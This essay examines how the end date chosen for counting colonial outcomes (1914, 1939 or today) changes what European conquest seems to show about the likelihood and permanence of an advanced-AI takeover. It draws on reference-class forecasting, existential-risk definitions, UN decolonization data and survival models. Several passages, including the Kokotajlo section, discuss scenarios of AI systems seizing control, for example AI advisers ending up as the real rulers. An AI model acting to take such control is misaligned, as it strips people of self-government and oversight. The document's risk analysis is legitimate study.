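# Decolonization after 1945 and the choice of end date for colonial outcomes

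## Colonial history as evidence about advanced AI, and why the end date matters

Decolonization is the ending of colonial rule, in which a foreign state governs a territory and denies its people sovereignty. The word usually refers to the decades after the Second World War, when Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal gave up or lost nearly all of their overseas possessions and most of the colonies became independent states. European governments ruled much of Asia and most of Africa in 1939, but very little of either by 1980.

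Colonial history also appears in debates about advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed humans at nearly all tasks, including those on which power depends. Some writers on AI risk cite European conquest as evidence of what happens when a much stronger party meets a weaker one. How that evidence looks depends on the end date, the year chosen for judging the outcome. Historians usually place the widest extent of colonial rule in 1914 or 1939, and in either year a great many of the weaker societies were under foreign government. Today most of the same territories are sovereign.

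### Reference classes and base rates

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of an insurer that estimates how likely a driver is to crash next year. The insurer looks at past accidents among similar drivers, such as those in the same city, and then narrows the group by age or type of car. This group is the reference class, and the share of it that had an accident is the base rate. If 50 out of 1,000 such drivers crashed last year, the base rate is 5%. Narrowing the group makes its members more like the driver in question but leaves fewer of them to count.

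Rule by advanced AI has never happened, so it has no observed frequency. That is the main reason people look for a class of similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff defends this practice by citing research on forecasting. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that people usually make more realistic estimates by looking at how similar cases turned out than by reasoning from the details of the case in front of them. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters tend to start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff adds a reason more specific to AI. A common argument for AI risk holds that almost any capable agent will seek resources and try to preserve itself. If so, earlier capable agents should have done the same, and their behaviour can be used to test the argument.

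His exercise was, to his knowledge, the first attempt to collect reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). He estimated two quantities: the chance that such a system drives humans extinct, and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control. His summary has six classes:

- the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those around it
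- known threats of human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics
- governments and corporations, which he treats as agents more capable than any one person
- past inventions
- the AI systems built so far
- defects in consumer products such as cars and drugs

From these he estimates a chance of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. For control of human resources he estimates 5% to 60%, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%. He describes the work as rough and asks readers not to treat the numbers as definitive.

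The figures for control come from four of the classes and differ widely. Over fifty years his weighted average is 6% for intelligent species, 14% for major inventions, 20% for governments and corporations, and about 30% for AI's share of the economy, which he extrapolates from forecasts of automation. The 6% depends a good deal on which species he counts. Humans use about half of the world's land, but the other seven species of great ape took no comparable share, so he also enters the human figure divided by eight, and again divided by 450 for all primates. A reader who thinks that only humans are a fair comparison for advanced AI would drop those rows and get a much higher number.

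Contact between human societies is not one of the six classes. Freitas-Groff considered counting the disappearance of indigenous peoples, using for example a forecast that 90% of minority languages will die out. He left it out because much of what such figures capture is "absorption or assimilation", which is not really extinction. This seems a good reason to exclude the material from the estimate of extinction, but not from the estimate of control, which is meant to measure loss of control. A people absorbed by a conqueror has lost its land and its government even if its descendants are numerous. He allows that he has probably omitted some classes, and conquest looks like one to add.

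It would also add a kind of case that his data lack, in which the stronger party took control, kept it for some generations and then gave it up. Apart from the figures on inventions, nearly all his inputs are either a snapshot of control that someone holds now or a rising trend that he continues. For example, human land use has grown, so in one row he extends the growth until it reaches 100%. Continuing trends in this way accounts for part of the increase in his figure for AI control, which, averaged over the classes, is 14% for the first ten years, 16% for the first fifty and 33% eventually.

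One objection to any exercise of this kind, called "reference-class tennis", is that each side proposes the class it prefers, and the choice between them rests on the same intuitions that the method was supposed to replace. Freitas-Groff grants some of this but replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

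Narayanan and Kapoor go further. They place predictions on a spectrum from coin tosses, where past experience is a very good guide, through car accidents to geopolitical events, where the choice of reference class is already fuzzy. In their view, extinction by AI lies beyond the far end and has no reference class, so animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths cannot help anyone predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

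Colonial conquest does no better on either point. It could bear on the conditional question of what happens to a weaker party once another has become much stronger and pursues its own interests. The critics object mainly to using precise probabilities as a basis for public policy, and they accept that past events can yield qualitative insight, which colonial history can probably supply.

### Five centuries of European empire

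Accounts of European overseas empire often begin in 1415, when Portugal took Ceuta on the Moroccan coast. Over the next three and a half centuries, European states conquered most of the Americas and gained footholds in Asia and along the coasts of Africa. They then lost a large part of this territory in fifty years. Fighting between Britain and its thirteen North American colonies broke out in 1775, and the colonies declared independence the next year. A slave uprising in the French colony of Saint-Domingue led to Haiti's independence in 1804. Brazil separated from Portugal in 1822, and Spain's defeat at Ayacucho, in Peru, in 1824 ended its rule on the American mainland. By 1825 most of the Americas was independent, but in most of the new states power was held by descendants of European settlers rather than by the peoples Europeans had conquered.

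Expansion then resumed and lasted until the eve of the First World War. Africa came fully under colonial rule only at the end of the nineteenth century. Between the wars the map changed little. Britain and other victors took over German colonies and Ottoman provinces as mandates, governing them on behalf of the League of Nations. Egypt became independent in 1922, but Britain kept control of the Suez Canal and a say in its security. Iraq followed in 1932.

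After 1945 the empires broke up within about thirty years. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, Sudan in 1956, and most of Britain's colonies on the African mainland by 1966. Portugal's African colonies became independent in the mid-1970s. Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence in 1965, but Britain refused to recognize it, and the country became independent as Zimbabwe only in 1980.

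The political scientist David Abernethy divides this history into five phases: expansion from 1415 to 1773, contraction to 1824, expansion again to 1913, an unstable balance between the wars, and contraction from 1940 to 1980. A 2002 review of his book *The Dynamics of Global Dominance* objects that he dated the phases of expansion "with questionable precision". The objection is partly right, because no single year marks the change from contraction to expansion. Britain was conquering much of India in the same decades in which it lost the thirteen colonies and Spain lost the American mainland. The scheme also leaves out the Russian, Ottoman and Japanese empires, which belong in any full count of strong states meeting weak ones.

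The rough sequence is not in dispute, and it is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from a single date. An observer in 1825 could reasonably have concluded that overseas empire was ending, and would have been wrong for the next ninety years. European rule over most of the world could have looked permanent in 1913, but most of it was gone fifty years later.

### One territory, two answers

Suppose a researcher wants a base rate for what happens to weaker societies. She lists each society that met a European power and records whether the stronger party ended up ruling it. For the Gold Coast, a British colony in West Africa, she records "subjugated" if her end date is 1914 or 1939. She records "sovereign" if her end date falls after Kwame Nkrumah led the colony to independence as Ghana in 1957.

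The Gold Coast's entry changes with the table's end date because the colony became independent decades after it was conquered. The single column therefore mixes the question of whether a stronger party tends to subjugate a weaker one with the question of whether the subjugation lasts. For the Gold Coast, the answer to the first is yes, and no later event can change that. The answer to the second is no, but nobody could have known that in 1939.

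A little arithmetic shows how the two combine. For any end date,

share under foreign rule at the end date = (share ever subjugated by then) × (share of those not yet free by then).

Suppose that nine of ten imaginary territories fall to an empire before 1914. If none of the nine has become independent by 1939, the share under foreign rule in that year is 9/10 × 9/9, or 90%. If eight of them are independent today, the share is now 9/10 × 1/9, or 10%. A writer who reports 90% and one who reports 10% agree that strength led to conquest in 90% of cases, though they may think they disagree. Their figures differ only in the second factor, the share of conquered territories still under foreign rule. That share was still 100% in 1939 because the reversals, meaning recoveries of formal sovereignty, had not yet happened. How many people and territories the real figures cover and whether formal sovereignty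 is the right thing to count are separate questions.

The choice between 1939 and today as the end date should therefore matter much less than it seems to for the claim that a stronger party will probably take over, because we can count every society that ever came under foreign rule. The end date does matter a great deal for any claim that the takeover would be permanent.

### Why permanence matters for AI risk

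Many of the people most worried about AI do claim that the harm could be permanent. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which he describes as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This could happen through extinction, a collapse of civilization from which humans never recover, or an unrecoverable dystopia, where civilization survives in a terrible form that it cannot leave. Rule by advanced AI over living humans would be such a dystopia if conditions were bad enough and there was no way out.

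In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode about his book, Ord explained why permanence matters so much. People in the future will probably be richer and more capable than people now, so one would expect them to be better placed to solve their own problems. But they could not repair an "irrevocable loss", however capable they became. The Gold Coast's loss of independence was not irrevocable. The generation that lost it could not win it back, but a later generation did. On Ord's definition, the analogous event for humanity as a whole would not be an existential catastrophe, however much it harmed the people who lived through it.

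Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk already required that the outcome "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, according to Convergence Analysis, a research group that has compared the standard definitions. The group also points out that Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague and still counts a collapse as permanent if "some remote chance of recovery" remains. He dates a slow catastrophe from the point of no return, even if the worst effects come later. A takeover that humans had a one in a million chance of undoing would therefore qualify, but one that they had a fair chance of undoing within a century or two would not.

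Observers at the time may be unable to tell lasting domination from temporary domination. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses this difficulty using an example close to the colonial one, in which a totalitarian regime uses AI to take over the world and looks very likely to be permanent. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, an observer shortly after the takeover cannot be certain that one has occurred, since the regime may turn out to be short-lived. Greaves also considers definitions based on expected value, the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Under these definitions, the takeover can count as a catastrophe immediately, because the available evidence makes an enormous loss likely, and a later collapse of the regime does not show that the judgement was mistaken.

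Someone who counts colonies in 1939 is in the same position as Greaves's observer. A person in Accra that year might have had good grounds to expect British rule to last, and "subjugated, probably for good" could have been a sensible entry in the table, even though it was false. A table that ends in 1939 is a sound record of what people could reasonably believe under colonial rule, but it stops too early to show how long such rule lasts. A writer who uses it to support a fear of permanent AI rule needs a further argument that AI rule would have no counterpart to the later reversals.

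Some worries about AI do not depend on a takeover being permanent. Freitas-Groff's estimate of control measures the share of resources that AI would hold. It does not require that AI hold them forever or that humans be worse off, and he notes that takeover in his sense could even increase human potential. A takeover that humans reversed after eighty years might still kill a great many of them and would dominate the lives of everyone born during it. The relevant count for that worry is the number of societies ever conquered, which Ghana's independence in 1957 does not reduce.

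## The case for counting at the imperial peak, in 1914 or 1939

A table that stops at the peak of colonial rule, in 1914 or 1939, lists nearly all of Africa and much of Asia as subjugated and omits everything that has happened to those territories since. Some of the reasons for stopping there are good, even though the omission looks like a mistake. Writers on AI who cite conquest seldom state an end date, so it helps to look first at what they take from the history.

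### What AI writers infer from conquest

The Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century attract writers on AI because the conquerors were so few. Kokotajlo (2020) compared three of them in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, written for the research group AI Impacts. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he led the final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him, though Spain did not fully control the region until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had seized enough ports to carry out a plan to dominate Indian Ocean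 trade.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of its target and bitter infighting. Its technology and cunning need only be somewhat better than its opponents'. He doubts that technology explains the whole pattern. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and sailed home, they would probably not have taken Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the conquerors had learned from earlier conquests. He concludes that an AI takeover may not need miraculous weapons. For example, humans with AI advisers might defeat other humans, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

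Readers objected that disease had been important. Kokotajlo added a caveat limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long histories. Albuquerque's campaign supports the withdrawal, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to it. Kokotajlo also warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They can still support a claim about how a takeover might succeed. His accounts stop once the conqueror has won, so Spain's loss of Mexico and Peru three centuries later does not weaken them.

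*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, pairs thirteen risks from superintelligent AI with historical cases. Its part on unequal power claims that a much more capable arrival takes over and "locks in a system that the less capable original agents cannot undo". The cases include the British in Australia, Cortés, Pizarro, the Scramble for Africa (the division of the continent among European states in the late nineteenth century) and the East India Company, a British trading firm that came to rule much of India.

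Africa and India fit this claim badly. The British government took over from the East India Company in 1858 and left India in 1947, and the African colonies are now sovereign states. The essay mentions neither ending when it discusses these two cases. Australia fits much better, because independence there went to the settlers. The essay also makes a weaker, more defensible version of the claim, that undoing the stronger party's work takes "extreme and coordinated effort". One of its examples is Napoleon, whom only an enormous coalition could dislodge.

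The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, worries less about AI escaping human control than about the people who control it. In a scenario he calls a tail risk, human-level AI concentrates the world economy in very few hands. Elites no longer need workers or soldiers, so they dismantle democratic institutions, and people stop learning skills that machines have made worthless. He calls the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent, and perhaps a more instructive one than earlier waves of automation. His comparison concerns the damage to a people's work, beliefs and institutions. Formal independence might leave all of that damage in place, so whether a table stops in 1939 or today matters less to his argument than to most.

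Some writers use first contact mainly as an image. In *The Silicon Conquistadors*, Lobo puts humanity in the position of the Aztecs or the Māori on the eve of contact, and quotes a 2024 book in which Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt liken AI's arrival to that of the conquistadors. His one example of conquest being reversed is Latin America's rebellion against "Mother Spain", which he recalls when arguing that people would resist even a kindly AI ruler.

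### Reasons to stop at the peak

The best time to measure how a large difference in power affects the weaker side is while it is having that effect. By 1945 the Second World War had exhausted several of the countries that ruled empires, so a table for today mixes the effects of European strength with the effects of that war. A table for 1914 leaves out the effects of the war.

Some evidence suggests that the size of the gap in power mattered. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, a blog post, compares the British settlement of New Zealand and Australia. Māori and Aboriginal Australians both suffered catastrophic losses. But the Māori had quickly adopted firearms, built strong fortifications and had leaders with whom the British could negotiate, and they secured a treaty and kept more of their land. Aboriginal Australians lived in smaller, more scattered groups, and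 the British treated their country as nobody's land. The timing also differed. Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years later, when its treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment and a humanitarian movement was under way at home.

A peak count also assumes that outside shocks ended colonial rule, but some of the pressure already came from within the empires. According to 1914-1918-online's *Colonial Empires after the War/Decolonization*, Sir Henry Wilson, the head of the British army after the First World War, thought the imperial system was close to collapse. Ireland had forced its way out, Egypt was about to negotiate a new settlement, and India was in mass upheaval. *Interwar Crises and Europe's Unfinished Empires* places the height of European overseas empire in 1914–45, but treats the frequent use of violence in the colonies as a sign that Europe's control was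 limited. The map of 1939 therefore probably exaggerates how much control Europe had.

A second reason is that people lived and died under colonial rule before it ended. France took Algiers in 1830 and left Algeria in 1962. An entry of "sovereign" for Algeria today describes a country that someone born in Algiers in 1850 who died there in 1920 never saw. One can measure time under colonial rule in person-years. A territory of one million people under foreign rule for eighty years accounts for 80 million person-years, and later independence does not reduce that total.

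This seems to me the soundest of the reasons, but it does not quite justify choosing 1914 or 1939. A table for 1939 gives the same entry to Ethiopia, which Italy had held for three years, and to Angola, where Portugal had ruled parts of the coast for more than three centuries. Duration suits the argument better than status on any one date. Our World in Data's *Years a country was a European overseas colony* (2023) measures duration as the running total of years each country has spent under overseas rule by eight European powers.

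Another defence of the peak concerns the conditions under which colonies became free. Suppose that a reversal can happen only under certain conditions, such as a metropole weakened by war. Let *c* be the chance that the conditions arise, and *r* the chance of a reversal once they have arisen. Then

share of conquered territories that stay under foreign rule = 1 − *c* × *r*.

In the earlier example of ten imaginary territories, nine fell to an empire and eight of those nine later became free. If the conditions arose for all nine, then *c* is 1, *r* is 8/9, and the share still under foreign rule is 1/9. If *r* were the same for rule by advanced AI but the conditions could never arise, *c* would be 0 and the share still under AI rule would be 1, the same share that a table for 1939 shows for foreign rule. If the conditions had an even chance of arising, the share would be 5/9, or about 56%.

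Someone who is sure that nothing like the circumstances of 1945 to 1975 could occur under AI rule should use the peak figure, however many colonies have become independent since. The choice of figure therefore depends on *c*, and we can't estimate *c* for AI from colonial history alone. But that history suggests that the conditions were less unusual than the case for the peak figure requires. Spanish America broke away after Napoleon invaded Spain, and most of Asia and Africa did so after the Second World War. Wars among strong states have weakened imperial powers more than once, and rival AI systems might conceivably weaken one another too.

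The remaining reason is that a permanent AI takeover of the whole world would need to happen only once, whereas colonial history consisted of many separate attempts at domination, and a failed revolt in one place did not prevent a successful one elsewhere. In the example, eight of nine conquests were temporary, which may reassure a reader, but one territory in ten is still under foreign rule, and a one in ten chance of losing humanity's future for good would be terrifying.

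That point is correct, but it applies equally to a table for today, the source of the 10%. It shows how much weight to give a small chance of permanence, but it doesn't make permanence more likely.

### 1914 and 1939 compared

The two usual dates for the peak lie on either side of the First World War, and several territories changed hands between them.

| Territory | 1914 | 1939 |
|---|---|---|
| German colonies in Africa and the Pacific | German rule | Mandates under several of the victors |
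| Ottoman Syria and Palestine | Ottoman rule | French and British mandates |
| Iraq | Ottoman rule | Independent since 1932, with British bases |
| Ireland | Part of the United Kingdom | Self-governing since 1922, except the north |
| Egypt | British occupation | Independent since 1922, with British troops at the Suez Canal |
| Ethiopia | Independent | Italian since 1936 |
| Manchuria | Chinese | Japanese puppet state since 1932 |

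Most of these changes make little difference to the count. Germany had the third-largest colonial empire by area in 1914, according to the University of Münster's *Colonialism*, with land in seven present-day states from Namibia to Papua New Guinea. It gave up all of this land in the Treaty of Versailles. For the inhabitants one foreign government replaced another, so the seven states count as subjugated in both 1914 and 1939. In theory the victors held their mandates in trust, but the official Canada Year Book for 1936, available online from Statistics Canada, lists Western Samoa and New Guinea among the territories "added to the Empire".

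The Ottoman lands are harder to classify. Syria and Palestine became colonies between 1914 and 1939 if only European empires count, but their status may not have changed if every foreign empire counts and Ottoman rule over Arabs is considered foreign. Manchuria is excluded if Japan is not counted as a colonial power.

Wikipedia's *Demographics of the British Empire* cites the economic historian Angus Maddison for a figure of 412 million people in the empire in 1913, out of 1,791 million in the world, or 23%. If the 412 million includes the United Kingdom's own population of some 45 million, the rest of the empire held about a fifth of the world's people. The University of Münster gives a similar share by area, putting British colonies and protectorates at almost a quarter of the Earth's land at the end of the nineteenth century.

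In a French school textbook from the publisher Editis, a table for 1939 shows seven European powers ruling a total of about 654 million people in Africa, Asia and the Americas, somewhat over a quarter of a world population of roughly 2.3 billion. Britain ruled about 475 million of them, 15% more than in 1913, but the world's population had grown faster, so the proportion under British rule had probably slipped a little. These figures are rough. The area given for British America is so large that it must include Canada, which governed itself, and the table omits the colonies of Japan and the United States. One exercise in the textbook is to explain why 1939 can count as the high point of colonization and to identify the important state that is missing, presumably Germany.

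The choice of year depends on the argument. A count in 1914 better shows the effect of unequal power before any great war among the empires, while a count in 1939 includes more people under European rule.

### Whether the peak is an arbitrary extreme

The main objection to both dates is that researchers choose them because they are extreme. Any quantity that rises and then falls looks large at its maximum, so a researcher who judges colonialism by its widest extent may be misled. A table that ends in 1939 also stops before the reversals happened, a problem statisticians call right-censoring.

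Defenders of the peak can reply that they need no maximum. Any date before the power gap narrowed, they say, would give much the same answer. Counts of colonies allow a rough test. Voronoi's *Charting the Historical Prevalence of European Overseas Colonies* (2024) gives these numbers:

| Year | Colonies |
|---|---|
| 1800 | 45 |
| 1850 | 32 |
| 1900 | 84 |
| 1950 | 82 |
| 2000 | 0 |

The figures for 1900 and 1950 support the reply, since they are nearly equal and nobody chose either date for being extreme. The figure for 1850 does not support it, because the number of colonies was then well under half of what it would be in 1900, even though Britain was the leading industrial power.

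Part of the dip in 1850 comes from what is being counted. Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies* (2023) counts how many of today's countries eight European powers ruled from overseas in a given year. Mexico and Peru had left the count by 1850, but people of European descent still held most of the power there, and the descendants of the Aztecs and Incas had not recovered what Cortés and Pizarro took. The dip would be much shallower in a count of conquered peoples who still lived under the conquerors or their heirs. The rest of the dip is there because Europe had not yet conquered most of Africa. A defender can say that the decisive gap in weapons and medicine opened there only later in the century. That may be true, but the defender has to date the gap from the weapons and medicine themselves, because using the conquest as evidence of the gap would be circular.

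The 1950 figure also makes the reply look stronger than it is. Our World in Data uses the latest end date in its sources, so a country stays in the count until all the sources that give a date agree that colonial rule had ended. A country under two colonizers counts twice. More important, each country has equal weight whatever its size. British Asia, most of it India, held about 398 million of the 654 million people in the 1939 table. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, so by 1950 well over half of the people in that table had left European rule, while the number of colonies was almost the same as in 1900. In a count of people instead of countries, the answer had already changed by 1950, when Britain was still far stronger than any of its remaining colonies.

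## The case for counting after decolonization

The main argument for counting after decolonization is that a researcher who wants to know whether domination lasts has to follow it long enough to see whether it ends. Writers on AI risk do not seem to have worked out this argument in detail, so the version below is a reconstruction, not any particular author's.

A count of colonial outcomes taken at the empires' peak puts short-lived and long-lasting colonies in the same category, which matters if someone cites the empires as evidence that AI systems, once in control, would stay there. In 1939 most African colonies were between forty and sixty years old. According to Baripedia's *The major stages of European expansion*, a set of lecture notes, colonization lasted about 80 years in sub-Saharan Africa and three and a half centuries in America. Spanish rule in Mexico lasted about two and a half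 centuries beyond the age that British rule in Nigeria had reached in 1939. Someone who saw only the first half-century of each could not have told which would last longer.

Another advantage of a late end date is that the exact year hardly matters. Our World in Data's count of colonies has been zero since 1985, so 1990, 2000 and 2026 all give the same result, while 1939 and 1961 give quite different ones. Jansen and Osterhammel (2017), in *Decolonization*, place the decisive phase in the three decades after the Second World War, though they warn that the time frame varies by theme and region.

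An end date after a wave of independence can still mislead, as 1825 would have. The historian Frederick Cooper (2024) describes how empires "blossomed with renewed vigor" between the first and second waves of decolonization. But he also thinks the second wave, unlike the first, dealt a blow to the very idea of empire. That is some reason to expect today's count to hold up better than one from 1825 would have, though forty years is a short observation period.

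### The United Nations figures

According to the United Nations, the usual source for the size of the change, 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in territories that depended on colonial powers when the organization was founded in 1945. That total must include India, since it could not be so large otherwise, even though India was a founding member of the UN two years before its independence. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since 1945. Today 17 "Non-Self-Governing Territories", with fewer than 2 million inhabitants, remain on the UN list. UN News' *UN chief urges renewed push to complete decolonization as 17 territories remain* (2026) reported the same number when the committee that monitors the list opened its 2026 session.

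Most of the 17 territories are small islands. Britain administers ten, the United States three, France two and New Zealand one. The last is Western Sahara, which Spain left in 1976 and Morocco claims. Western Sahara has more than a third of the list's total population, while Pitcairn has about fifty people. "Subjugated" would be an odd entry for some of these places. In 1995, 74% of Bermudian voters rejected independence. Tokelau voted on self-determination in 2006 and 2007, and both votes fell just short of the required two-thirds majority. New Caledonia is harder to classify, because many supporters of independence boycotted the last of its three recent referendums.

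Leaving the list is not the same as becoming independent. A General Assembly resolution of 1960 recognizes three ways for a territory to reach full self-government: independence, free association with an independent state, and integration into one. Alaska and Hawaii came off the list in 1959 as American states. France turned Réunion, Martinique, Guadeloupe and French Guiana into overseas departments. Hong Kong and Macau came off in 1972 at China's request, when Britain and Portugal still governed them. In all, 17 territories left the list for good without becoming independent, and by coincidence another 17 are still on it. The share of territories that ended in independence is therefore roughly

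80 / (80 + 17 + 17) = 70%.

The share is much higher by population. The territories that left the list by other routes have about 15 million inhabitants today, most of them in Hong Kong and Puerto Rico. Adding the 2 million people still on the list gives 17 million, or about 2% of the original 750 million. So the share of the colonial world of 1945 that recovered or gained formal sovereignty is 70% counting territories and 98% counting people. The first figure gives Pitcairn the same weight as India, and the second mostly reflects outcomes in Asia.

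Neither figure covers land empires such as the Soviet Union or peoples who live inside existing states, such as Native Americans. Adding the Soviet republics would raise the rate of reversal, and adding indigenous peoples would lower it.

### A tally for four dates

The next table compares the peak with the aftermath. The sums in the colonies column list British, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Belgian, German, Italian and Dutch possessions, in that order.

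| Year | Colonies | People under colonial rule | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 54 + 21 + 2 + 6 + 1 + 12 + 3 + 2 = 101 | 31% of 1,791 million = about 555 million | 31% |
| 1939 | 53 + 26 + 2 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 94 | 654 million | 654 / 2,300 = 28% |
| 1975 | 13 + 3 + 1 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 22 | about 25 million | 25 / 4,000 = 0.6% |
| 2026 | 0, or 17 on the UN list | under 2 million | 2 / 8,200 = 0.02% |

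The counts of colonies down to 1975 come from Voronoi's *The Number of European Colonies by Country (1450-2000)*, which reproduces Our World in Data's figures. The 1914 population is based on an estimate that the Western empires' possessions held 31% of the world's people in 1913. The 1939 figure comes from the French textbook. The 1975 total is a rough sum. Mozambique had about 10 million people, Angola about 7 million and Rhodesia about 6 million, and the other territories were small.

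In 1975 the number of colonies was 23% of its 1939 level, but the number of people living in them was only about 4% of its 1939 level. The remaining colonies were mostly small islands and the Portuguese territories in Africa. The 1975 count also lags slightly, because it includes each country through the calendar year of its independence. Angola and Mozambique became independent during 1975 but drop out in 1976, when the total falls to 15. Double counting matters less. In 1950 the sum over the eight powers is 84, while Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies by region* (2023), which counts each country once, gives 82.

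The zero for 2026 needs a stronger warning. Our World in Data takes its dates from a dataset by Bastian Becker, who combined four older datasets and included only countries that are independent today. The number of colonies in the data was therefore bound to reach zero, and Hawaii and Martinique cannot appear as places that stayed under foreign rule. Reading the fall from 101 to 0 as a reversal rate of 100% means choosing the cases by their outcome. The UN list is a better basis because administering governments drew up its first version in 1946, before anyone knew which territories would become independent. That is a good reason to prefer the 70% and the 98% to the 100%.

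### Right-censoring

A table that stops in 1939 is right-censored, meaning that it gives only a minimum length of foreign rule for places that were still colonies that year. Similarly, when a medical trial ends after two years, researchers know that a surviving patient lived for at least two years, but not how long she lived.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that in each year every remaining colony has the same probability *h* of becoming free. After one year the share still under foreign rule is 1 − *h*, after two years it is (1 − *h*)², and after *T* years

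share still ruled = (1 − *h*)^*T* ≈ exp(−*hT*).

The average length of foreign rule in this model is 1/*h* years. If *h* is 1% a year, foreign rule lasts 100 years on average, and 58% of colonies are still under it after 54 years. Every colony can therefore eventually become free even if most are still under foreign rule at an early date.

Ten territories that European rulers took or claimed in 1884 and 1885 can serve as a test: the Congo, Togo, Cameroon, Tanganyika, South West Africa, Bechuanaland, British Somaliland, Upper Burma, eastern New Guinea and the Spanish Sahara. They are familiar cases, not a random sample. Burma became independent in 1948, the Congo, Togo, Cameroon and Somaliland in 1960, Tanganyika in 1961, Bechuanaland (now Botswana) in 1966 and Papua New Guinea in 1975. At the end of 1975, South Africa still governed South West Africa (now Namibia), and Spain was handing over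 the Sahara to Morocco and Mauritania.

| Observed in | Years since 1885 | Still under foreign rule | Model with *h* = 1% | Model with *h* = 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 29 | 10 of 10 | 75% | 59% |
| 1939 | 54 | 10 of 10 | 58% | 38% |
| 1975 | 90 | 2 of 10 | 41% | 20% |

A rate of 1.8% a year matches the result for 1975 but fits the earlier dates badly. It implies that about six of the ten would have been free by 1939. If the cases were independent, the chance that none was free by then would be 0.38 to the tenth power, or less than 1 in 15,000.

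The failure creates a problem for the peak count that goes beyond stopping early. A statistician in 1939 who understood censoring would have had 10 × 54 = 540 colony-years of foreign rule with no reversals. If *h* had been above 3/540, or about 0.56% a year, she would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a reversal, because exp(−3) is about 0.05. She would therefore have concluded that *h* was below 0.56% and predicted that at least 82% of the territories would still be under foreign rule in 1975, when only 20% were. She would have corrected properly for the early end date, but on the assumption that the rate would stay the same.

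The rate did not stay the same, as the yearly counts of colonies confirm.

| Period | Colonies at start | Colonies at end | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1939 | 101 | 94 | 0.3% |
| 1945–1960 | 93 | 75 | 1.4% |
| 1960–1961 | 75 | 57 | 24% |
| 1961–1975 | 57 | 22 | 6.6% |

These are net falls, and new conquests hide a few exits in the first row. Even so, a colony's chance of becoming free was many times higher in the 1960s than between the wars. When *h* changes from year to year, the formula becomes

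share still ruled = exp(−(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*_T)),

in which a few years with a very high rate can outweigh decades with almost none. Anyone who wants to predict the end of a long domination then needs to know what causes the high years, and the age of the domination will not help much.

### What Strang and Fazal measured

In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987* (1991), the sociologist David Strang tested whether age helps by following the breakdown of the Western overseas empires. He used event-history analysis, which suits censored data because each colony contributes every year in which it could have become independent, whether or not it did. The rate for a period is the number of independences divided by the number of colony-years. Strang used nonparametric estimates, which let the rate take whatever value the data give in each period instead of fitting a smooth curve.

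Strang found that the rate of decolonization varied greatly over historical time but hardly at all with the age of the colony. Other things being equal, a colony two centuries old was about as likely to become independent in a given year as one fifty years old. This is evidence against the ideas that old colonies are more secure and that every colony will free itself once it has been a colony for long enough. Strang took the pattern as a sign that the processes behind decolonization were mainly external to the colony, and argued in related work that the growth of citizenship in the ruling countries promoted it.

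The finding supports a late count, because the colonies still under foreign rule in 1939 had lasted through a period when the rate was low, and had not proved especially able to hold out against independence. But it also means that a late count cannot show how fast domination decays in general. Between 1914 and 1939 the average yearly fall was 0.3%. If an AI takeover happened in conditions like those, we could not use the speed of the 1960s to estimate how long it would last.

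Independence also seems to last once a state has it. Strang (1991), in *Anomaly and commonplace in European political expansion*, found that political units that Western states recognized as sovereign were much less likely to be colonized than unrecognized ones, and much less likely than dependencies to merge with others or dissolve. Since nearly all former colonies now have such recognition, their entries in a late table are probably more stable than the entries for dependencies in an early one. Recognition may result from strength as well as protect the weak, though Strang argues that the balance of power does not easily explain the difference.

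In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal examined two hundred years of military invasion and occupation, from Poland to Iraq, to explain why some states disappear and others survive. About half of the states on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were in the most danger. Since 1945, however, states have rarely disappeared. She argues that this is because the United States has upheld a norm against conquest, and she warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

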